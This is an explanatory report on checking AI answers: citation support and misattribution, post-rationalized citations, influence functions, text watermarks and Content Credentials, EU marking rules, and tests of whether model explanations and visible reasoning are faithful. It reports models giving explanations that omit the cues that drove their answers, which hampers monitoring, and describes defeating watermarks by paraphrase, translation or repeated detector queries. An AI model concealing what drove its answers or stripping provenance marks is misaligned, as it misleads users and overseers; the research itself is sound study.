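Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, look much better. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports that a study of 98,020 claims found about 11% insufficiently supported. The rules in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) help explain the low figure. A claim can pass if a cited page merely implies it, and counts as omitted only if no cited page addresses it. The automated checker agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 verdicts, so the difference is probably due in part to the looser standard, not just to careless grading.

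A reader checking one sentence will probably open the nearest link. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* reports that this link supported only 30% to 46% of claims. Other links in the answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by search results the answer didn't cite, and at least 15% to 20% had no support in anything the system had retrieved. A claim that the nearest link doesn't support may therefore still have a source, but the reader often can't tell where it came from.

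### Which part of the system makes the mistake

A deep research system often divides the work among several agents, each a model with its own task. In Nvidia's AI-Q, for example, some agents search, others write notes on the results, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. Errors in a fact or its citation can arise whenever one agent passes work to another.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) check each agent's sentences against the material that agent received. If a sentence in the final report is wrong or badly cited, they test the orchestrator first. If its work was sound, they move back to the agent that supplied the information. Citation recall was 58.7% for the AI-Q system, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model.

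In AI-Q, the note-writing agents made mistakes in 71% of the sampled sentences, compared with 31% for the orchestrator. Yet the method attributed 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, partly because many notes never reach the report. The tracing also stops at the first mistake it finds, so if a note-writer and the orchestrator both erred, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were unsupported content, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a label that the notes had included.

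The team tried two simple fixes: giving the orchestrator original snippets instead of notes, and telling it not to use uncited information. Each raised recall from 64.5% to about 70% on a set of 50 questions. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so chance may account for some of the gain. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction.

A report's structure can also lead to errors when it calls for information that the search didn't find. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents filling these gaps from the model's stored knowledge. It found claims without support in the retrieved evidence in 25 of 100 reports from one system and 80 of 100 from another.

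### Real sources of the wrong kind

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, test whether real, working citations are still misleading. They put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models with web search and collected 761,495 citations that they could evaluate. In 30.6% of these, the answer distorted or invented the source's content. In 27.1%, the type of source didn't suit the subject, and in 5.1% the source's purpose clashed with the question, as when an answer to a factual question cites a promotional page.

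To judge suitability, the team made a grid of ten subject areas and six types of publication, which specialists rated. A personal blog fails on a medical question, for example. This can't identify an excellent blog or a mistaken official page, so it is a test of the category and not of the page. (How to check whether the page itself is reliable is a separate problem, which comes later.)

Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable type of source for only 8% of its citations but misreported the source in 42%. For Claude Haiku the figures were 30% and 12%. A developer who checked only whether sources supported the claims would prefer Haiku and might not notice how often it relied on blogs. Seo and colleagues suspect that the providers' search systems explain much of this pattern, since models from the same provider tend to cite similar kinds of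 sources.

### Whether the cited document influenced the answer

A document can pass all four tests without having contributed to the answer. A model can state a fact it learned in training and then cite whichever passage seems to fit. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model with retrieval and found that its decision to cite a passage is separable from whether that passage is the source of the statement.

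Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, test for post-rationalized citations by copying four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite, then asking the question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words from that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available.

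The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Without the planted words, it almost never moved. Three versions of the model with extra training that rewarded correct answers did no better. These rates measure how easily a few matching words can attract a citation, but they don't directly measure the share of ordinary citations that point to an unused source. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters.

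A more direct test is to remove a document and see what changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove retrieved documents one at a time, generate the answer again and compute

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the set of citations

Both changes range from 0 to 1. In their example, the question is whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and, out of ten documents, cited exactly the two it should have. By this measure, one of the cited documents had only weak influence, less than seven of the uncited ones.

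This finding is less damning than it sounds because the average influence score was 0.97. With ten documents and a maximum score of 1, even the lowest score must have been around 0.7 or higher, so removing any document changed most of the wording. "Weak" means below a threshold that normally equals the median for the example. The measure also doesn't distinguish a reworded answer from one that lost its evidence. Faizan and Alharthi used a model with only 3 billion parameters and reported influence for only this example, so their work shows a way to measure the gap between cited and influential documents but not how common it is.

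Support matters more than influence to a resident deciding whether to believe the injury figure. If the council's report had said 21% fewer injuries, it would have been good evidence even if the model had never used it. Influence matters more to a developer trying to find out where the 8 mph figure came from, because the page responsible may not be among those the answer cites. Removing retrieved documents won't help the developer if the model learned the figure in training.

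## Tracing origin: training data, watermarks and signed metadata

If the assistant learned the 8 mph figure in training, the page it came from is one of billions of documents in the training data. A developer can search those documents for the same words, or estimate which ones shaped the answer. A system can also add a watermark or signed metadata to a text or image when producing it, so that people who come across it later can find out where it came from.

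### Searching the training data for the same words

OLMoTrace is a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the full training data of its OLMo models. One model's data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Scanning all of it for every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace sorts it beforehand (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It treats the text from each position onwards as a separate entry and puts the entries in a fixed order, so a program can look up any phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

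OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual of them, about 23 for an answer of 460 tokens, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they match the question and answer. The search took 4.5 seconds on average over 98 conversations.

In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data. The user could then open the original web page and judge it. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as causes of the answer or evidence for it. The model may have learned the fact from a page that words it differently. For the 8 mph figure, OLMoTrace could return ten copies of the same error. If more than ten pages contained the phrase, it would show ten at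 random, which might not include the article they all copied.

Rewording defeats this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The new names broke long matches into short pieces found in many documents, so the true source of longer extracts no longer ranked first. The method also needs the complete training data, which most companies keep private.

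### Estimating which documents mattered

An influence function addresses cause more directly. It estimates how an answer would change if the developer removed one document and trained the model again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which for a document z and an answer a is

influence of z on a = ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text low probability. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss on a text would change with a small increase in each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters, and its inverse converts one document's gradient into a shift in those parameters. A positive score means removing the document should make the answer less likely.

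Suppose a toy model has one parameter, the average of 100 reported speed reductions, which is now 6 mph. The loss is half the squared error, so H is 1. The gradient is 6 − 8 = −2 for both a page that reports 8 mph and the answer "8 mph", and the influence is the product of the two gradients, 4. Dividing by the 100 reports gives a predicted increase of 0.04 in the loss on that answer if the page is removed. Removing the page and recomputing the average raises the loss by 0.0406.

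The estimate is this accurate because the toy model is exactly at the minimum of its loss. Developers rarely train a large model that far, and the usual corrections make the formula estimate something slightly different from the effect of removing a document. Removing one document is also the wrong test for a copied error. If a hundred pages repeat the 8 mph figure, removing any one of them changes very little, though together they may explain the answer.

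The other problem is the amount of computation required. Measuring the exact effect of removing a document takes one full retraining per document, and for a model with 8 billion parameters the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) approximated the Hessian and compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which let them search 365 million passages for a model of this size. Checking the results still takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours to test its attributions by retraining.

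The training passages that most influence a model's answer often don't state the fact in question. Chang and colleagues compared their method for finding influential passages with BM25, an ordinary keyword search. They measured influence by training the model for one more step on each passage and recording the change in the probability of the right answer. Their method was better at finding influential passages, while BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models with more training.

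Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test on small models. They trained a second model after removing sentences that linked the two names in a fact, such as Paris and France. They then looked at facts that only the first model had learned. For the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences contained both names, while 66% contained just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

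This is probably partly a flaw in the method, but models also seem to pick up facts from associations scattered over many sentences. A developer who traced the 8 mph figure this way might get a list of pages about speed limits, few of which mention it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the training data. The scores can help developers decide which documents to investigate, but they aren't good enough to assign blame.

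### How a text watermark works

A text watermark records a text's origin in its choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. After "The weather today was cold and", a model may rate "overcast" and "grey" about equally suitable, and a random number normally decides between them. With the watermark, a calculation using a secret key and the last few words decides instead. The same key may favour "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in another, so a reader sees no pattern. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports that SynthID-Text changes only this sampling step and that its detector doesn't need to run the model.

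An earlier scheme, from 2023, uses the key to divide the vocabulary into permitted and restricted words and pushes the model towards the permitted ones. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that in computer code this can produce a wrong function call or variable name. The objection applies less to Claude's watermark, because Anthropic uses it only where several words would do equally well.

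To score a text, the detector uses the key to work out which words it would have favoured and counts the matches. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) has an illustration in which a marked paragraph matches the key at 7 of 8 places where another word could have served, against 4 of 8 for an unmarked one. If each match in unmarked text is a coin toss, the surprise in a text with n such places is

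z = (matches − n/2) / √(n/4)

Seven out of eight gives z = 2.1, and unmarked text would score at least that high about 3.5% of the time. If the rate stays the same in a longer text, at 70 out of 80, z rises to 6.7 and the chance of unmarked text scoring that high falls below one in a hundred billion. Production detectors score words in more complex ways, but they also need enough text.

Factual writing offers fewer word choices that a watermark can mark. For example, only "Mathematica" is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so there is no choice to mark. The ten claims about the speed limit come to about 105 words, many of them numbers, dates and fixed terms. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, says that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*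 that the threshold for these is 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

### Paraphrase, translation and access to detectors

Rewriting a text replaces the words that carry its watermark. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), the SynthID detector recognised 59 watermarked texts before paraphrasing and only one of them afterwards. Those 59 were just 20% of the watermarked texts, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones. At those rates, in a batch of 500 watermarked and 500 human texts, it would flag 100 correctly and 27 wrongly, so about a fifth of the flagged texts would be human-written. The paper also cites a 2025 evaluation with better results for SynthID, with detection at 50% after paraphrasing and 23% after translation.

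These rates may not hold for Claude, since Anthropic hasn't published its settings. Other designs can do much better. *DenMark* (2026) presents a watermark for diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing from left to right. For one of the models tested, the detector still found about 95% of the watermarked texts, at a 1% false alarm rate, after GPT-4o mini translated them from English into Chinese and back. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that paraphrasing and back-translation weakened its watermark, though using longer texts restored some of the signal.

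Translation can also add Claude's watermark to an article that a person wrote, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. A positive result therefore means that Claude probably wrote, translated or heavily edited the text. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote it, because another company's model would use a different key or no watermark.

Most readers can't run the test. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is available only to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some companies that need it to comply with the law. Access is restricted because anyone with unlimited use of a detector could keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer flagged it. But the restriction also means that the resident who reads the answer about speed limits can't use the detector to check where it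 came from.

Image watermarks hide a signal in small changes to the picture. Google and OpenAI use SynthID for images from their models, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). *Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* (2026), a survey of these techniques, reports that marks in an image's frequency patterns generally survive JPEG compression and mild filtering. Changing the picture's geometry or having another AI model regenerate it can still make the marks undetectable.

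### Signed metadata and the chain of custody

Content Credentials are signed records attached to a file. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which some camera makers and photo editing programs use. The record includes details such as which tool made the file and how it was later edited. It also contains a hash, a short code computed from the file's content, and altered content produces a different hash. The organisation behind the camera, program or AI system usually signs the record with a private key.

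To verify a file, a viewer's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then checks the signature with the signer's public key and confirms that the signer's certificate leads back to an issuer on a trusted list. An edited photograph's record can include the record of the earlier version, which lets the software follow the chain of signatures back to the camera.

If all this succeeds, nobody has altered the signed content since the last signature. As *Authenticity Debt* points out, the standard can't stop a signer from signing something false, and it can't help if an attacker has compromised the certificate issuer. A file with no signature is unverified, but not necessarily fake.

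Signed metadata is easy to lose. Converting a file, saving it again, taking a screenshot or uploading it to a platform can strip the metadata, removing the evidence that supports a real photograph or the label on an AI image. *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) proposes a target of more than 95% of credentials surviving processing by social media platforms, but gives no measured survival rate to compare it with.

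Adoption by AI companies is easier to document. By December 2026, Anthropic had listed 19 Claude models that support both text watermarks and Content Credentials. For six older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. But counting the systems that add marks doesn't show how many files reach viewers with their marks intact. A policy adviser in Loth and colleagues' survey also pointed out that people can run open models without any watermark.

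### The law on marking AI content

Much of this adoption is a response to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video have had to add machine-readable marks to the output. A later amendment, which *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December 2026, so the duty now covers them too. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

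Visible labels come under separate rules, also in force since 2 August. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest need a clear label. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI. On 10 June 2026, the Commission published the voluntary code of practice, which sets out practical steps for meeting these mandatory duties. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at about 190.

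The labelling rule for text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label after an editor has reviewed it, even if the editor missed a false figure.

### Origin is not truth

A watermark on the assistant's answer would cover all ten claims, eight true and two false, so it would not help the resident tell them apart. A signed photograph of a quiet street can likewise appear above a false caption about the effect of the speed limit, because the signature covers only the picture. If the signed record includes a date, though, it may show that the picture predates the limit.

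Ding and colleagues use software vulnerability reports to argue against relying on origin. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports sent to the bug bounty programme of cURL, a widely used open-source project, were poor AI-generated text, and only about 5% of all reports were valid. The project's founder announced the end of the programme in January 2026. Based on these figures, a perfect filter for that AI text would have raised the share of valid reports only from about 5% to about 6%. Requiring submitters to sign their reports wouldn't solve the problem either, since "the signature proves who submitted it, not whether it is true". Ding and colleagues would instead use software to test each reported flaw.

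Loth and colleagues favour provenance. Between July and December 2025, they asked 21 specialists in AI, policy and disinformation to rate remedies for AI disinformation from 1 to 7. Public education about media scored highest, averaging 4.8. Watermarking and C2PA together averaged 4.2, and tools for detecting AI content 3.4. The gaps between these averages don't mean much with so few people, more than half of them from the EU, and 4.2 is barely above the middle of the scale. The ratings also don't compare provenance with automated fact-checking, because tools that detect AI content don't judge whether claims are true. The preference for provenance over verdicts on truth comes from the written answers, in which experts asked for context about where content came from and didn't want AI to be the "arbiter of truth".

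Their argument is stronger than their numbers. Anyone with the right software can get a definite answer about whether a certain key signed a certain file, without relying on a model's judgment. People still have to decide which signers to trust, but they can do that before they see the content. Signatures are therefore a partial exception to Kelly's argument that the model supplies the standard for its own answers.

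Provenance works best when the disputed claim is about origin. If somebody circulates a recording of the mayor, or a document that looks like the council's report, the main question is whether it came from them. A valid signature from the council can confirm that the report did. Provenance can also stop people from counting copies as independent evidence. If a dozen web pages with the 8 mph figure had kept signed records of their sources, a fact-checker could trace them all to one AI-written article.

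## Explanations and whether they report what produced the answer

If the resident asks why the assistant wrote that speeds fell by 8 mph, it may reply that several local websites gave the figure. That explanation is plausible but not necessarily true, because the model might have learned the figure in training and given it whatever the websites said. One way to find out is to change the figure on the websites and ask again. Many tests of explanations work roughly like this.

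### Three kinds of explanation

The reply to the resident is a justification written for the user. The model produces it after the answer, by predicting words as usual from the question and its own answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees that this later computation involves whatever produced the original answer. The model may only construct a plausible explanation for that answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that rates a film review as negative. The model may name "boring" as the word that mattered most, or claim that replacing "boring" with "great" would have made the rating positive. The second kind of justification is easier to test, because anyone can make the replacement.

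Visible step-by-step reasoning, often called chain of thought, comes before the answer. Because each new word depends on the text so far, this reasoning can affect the answer, while a justification written afterwards can't. The reasoning may still leave out something that influenced the answer.

Interpretability tools examine the model's internal activity instead. As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each word. The tools translate some of these into concepts or sentences that a person can read.

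### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it fits the way people reason, whether or not it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Agarwal and colleagues warned in 2024 that demand for user-friendly products was making explanations more plausible, possibly at the expense of faithfulness.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that reordering multiple-choice options could steer a model to a wrong answer, which the model then defended without mentioning the order. Agarwal and colleagues, who drew on that paper, illustrate the problem with a question about whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose it and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When option B was "implausible", the model chose it again and explained that goalkeepers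 or defenders typically take throws. Neither explanation mentions the option's letter, which seems to have determined the answer.

Other researchers plant a cue in the question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In three small open models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when asked for a reason, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

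Such tests work only when the cue sways the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that this happens less and less often with the strongest models, so the tests reveal less about them. They quote Anthropic, which wrote in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

### The counterfactual test

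A more general test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. For the resident's assistant, it could go like this:

1. Record the answer and the explanation: "8 mph, because several local websites give that figure."
2. Change something the explanation mentions, for instance by editing the retrieved pages to give 3 mph.
3. Predict the new answer from the explanation. If the websites decided the answer, it should now be 3 mph.
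4. Give the assistant the edited pages, ask again and compare.

If the assistant still answers 8 mph, the explanation was probably wrong about what mattered. One attempt isn't enough, because a model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that even removing a comma can change an answer, so a changed answer doesn't always show that the edited fact was important.

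*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) similarly defines faithfulness by comparing the factors an explanation presents as influential with those that actually influenced the answer. The method uses a second model to rewrite details of the question. It found explanations that hid the influence of social bias, and others that misstated which medical evidence had affected the answer.

Mayne and colleagues turn the test into a score. An observer predicts a model's answers to many changed questions, first knowing only its original answers and then with its explanations as well. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is

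NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the observer has gained 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.27, meaning the explanations removed about 27% of the observer's errors. A score of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they made prediction worse.

The observer is usually another language model, because thousands of human predictions would cost too much. But this observer may ignore the explanation and answer the question itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked observers to predict a model's answers on a classification task without giving them any information about the model. The model was wrong on half of the test cases, so an observer that always answered correctly would have scored 50%.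 On several datasets the observers scored above 70%, so they reproduced at least 40% of the model's errors without any help. NSG subtracts the score that observers reach without an explanation, but a small gain can still mean either that the explanation was poor or that the observer didn't use it.

### How much self-explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. A typical question describes a patient's age, cholesterol and chest pain, and asks whether he has heart disease. The other question in the pair describes another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two details. Other questions concern diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank customers, employees who may quit, and moral dilemmas. Five models served as observers.

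Explanations from all 18 models helped, with NSG between 11% and 37%. These are five of them:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |
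| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |

At best, explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors, and the observers were still wrong nearly one time in five. Very small models did worst, but among the commercial models, performance was not clearly linked to size.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help because of what a model knows about itself. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, which they see as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The advantage is consistent but small. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other families, so the replacements provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit.

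Explanations also helped stronger observers less, raising accuracy by about 5 points for the two best and 11 or 12 for the other three. Without explanations, all five too often expected a change in the question to change the answer, and the weaker ones made this mistake most. Explanations may therefore help partly just by conveying that the model's answer is fairly stable.

The "highly misleading" column gives the share of cases in which all five observers mispredicted the model after reading its explanation. The share ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% across the models for which the team reports it, but it can include cases the observers would have got wrong without the explanation.

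In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it made the car swerve. Both choices killed the men, so gender could explain them, but the stated principle can't explain the swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part.

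Explanations helped least with the moral dilemmas, where average NSG was 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. They made predictions about the dilemmas worse for all the Gemma 3 models. On the income questions, misleading explanations were no more common when a person's race, sex or age changed, but were more common when education or occupation changed, so concealed prejudice is probably not the main cause of them in general.

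Randomness in the models' answers isn't the main cause either. An observer who knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer to every question could have reached an NSG of 91%, compared with 35% from its explanations.

### Explaining mistakes in real conversations

A yes-or-no decision based on a short list of facts is probably easier to explain than an odd mistake in a long conversation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of case in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, running models mostly on prompts from real users. An AI agent then looked for unexpected behaviour, edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour recurred.

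One prompt contained a computer function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote that it returns 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed max and min to a and b without changing the calculation, only 1 of 30 responses was wrong.

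The names had evidently caused the model's error. Other explanations sounded just as reasonable but failed the test. The surrounding code didn't cause the error, which was about as common when the function appeared alone. Explaining the function better wasn't enough either, since a comment describing what the two numbers really did only cut the error rate from 87% to 73%.

In cases like this, observers who read two open models' own explanations predicted the effects of edits no better than observers who saw only the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that every test of faithfulness is a proxy, so conclusions can vary with the model and the task. The less favourable result is more relevant to the resident, because asking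 why the assistant wrote "21%" means asking it to explain a mistake.

### What visible reasoning leaves out

Visible reasoning can miss the real cause too. One user asked Qwen3-8B for a story about two shows from a list of 14, and the model always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning mentions that the show was a big hit, but the show was also first on the list. When Karvonen and colleagues moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work showing that such omissions can make a model hard to monitor even when its reasoning appears faithful.

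*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the reasoning models gave for opposite answers. Models saw a document with a false claim, under instructions that gave more or less weight to their own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model accepted the claim under one instruction and rejected it under the other. The reasoning in the two answers had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 when the answers agreed and 0.14 for unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki both times as an astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted the claim that he was a politician in one case and rejected it in the other.

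Similarity is a crude measure here, since one sentence can reverse a conclusion while the rest stays the same. People who disagree also often cite the same facts. But someone who read only the facts about Seki could not have predicted which conclusion the model would reach.

Models seem to disclose more about planted hints in their reasoning than in their final answers. Jeripity Venkata cites a study by Yüksel and colleagues in which twelve models acknowledged influential hints 87.5% of the time in their reasoning and 28.6% of the time in their stated output. But more disclosure doesn't always make a model easier to predict. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' short justifications helped observers predict the models more than their reasoning did, although the reasoning was about five times as long.

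### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability tools do not rely on what the model writes about itself. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of them. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a prose description of the activations at a chosen word. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into separate features, each with a short label.

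The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. Its score was how often it rated an edit that changed the behaviour above one that didn't. For 1,294 edits to Gemma 3 27B's prompts, the observer scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with two of them.

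The tools mostly showed which concepts were present, not which of them caused the behaviour. Where an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The descriptions could also mislead. In one conversation, the user hadn't named a channel on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions referred to famous streamers. The observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

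Similar tools have worked well in experiments where researchers train a secret or a strange goal into a model and then look for it. The hidden concept stands out because nothing in the conversation accounts for it. In the cases Karvonen and colleagues studied, the cause was in the prompt, where the observer could already read it. They also limited the tools to reading activations. Methods that change activations might do better, but using them is close to running the experiment that the observer is supposed to predict.

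A strong internal signal can also be misleading. Eftekharizadeh looked for traces of the expert cue and, in one model, found a pattern of activity that tracked it closely. Altering this pattern shifted the model's word probabilities as it explained its answer, but a pattern fitted to scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore had little to do with the cue, so the shift isn't good evidence that the explanation used the cue, though it may still have used it.

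### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues had more success with training. They showed a model one of its own conversations, described an edit and asked whether the edit would change its behaviour. They determined the correct answer, yes or no, by measuring the edit's effect. After they trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000, both models predicted their own behaviour much better. The improvement carried over to conversations from a different source and to planted hints, which the training had not targeted.

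On new conversations, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations as an outside observer. The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection, because a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. This is in some tension with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations, though that advantage was small and came from a different task.

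In one test, a user added an opinion to a question about who had behaved badly in a dispute. After training, the larger model identified only 11% of the cases in which that opinion had changed its answer, up from none before. Teaching the models to write full explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the new explanations contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

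Self-reports can also respond to wording alone. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible task and had them rate their strain from 1 to 7 at every step. The models could use a tool whose description suggested it would relieve strain, but it did nothing for the task. After using it, they lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. The ratings might accurately reflect some internal state that the wording changed, but they did not reflect progress on the task.

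### Faithful explanations of false answers

An explanation can be faithful to a model's reasoning even when the answer is wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note. An explanation that Gemma relied on the names max and min would not have made its range for randomNum correct. Somebody has to work through the calculation or run the function to find the error.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. After learning who wrote what, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. That diagnosis may well be right, since the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer and the model usually assigned it to an adult. But when DeepSeek V4 saw the answers without any background, it had the lowest accuracy of the six models (23%) and the highest average confidence (88%).

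Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's justifications as arguments for people to evaluate, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The second claim seems too strong because, as with citations, a reader who opens the source named in a justification doesn't need to know whether the model used it.

The reader would still have to take that step even if a model scored high on the prediction test. A model that always repeated the first search result, and explained that it did so, could score a perfect 1 while passing on every error in that result.

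## How citations, explanations and AI verdicts change readers' trust

A link to the council's report helps the resident only if it changes how they judge the answer. Researchers have tested this by showing people AI answers with and without cues, which are links, explanations, warnings or verdicts that a reader can use to judge an answer.

### What a good cue does

A good cue leads readers to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Some cues just make every answer more believable. Suppose an assistant gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and readers see them with no cue, with cue A or with cue B:

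| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 70 | 40 | 130 |
| Cue A | 85 | 55 | 130 |
| Cue B | 80 | 25 | 155 |

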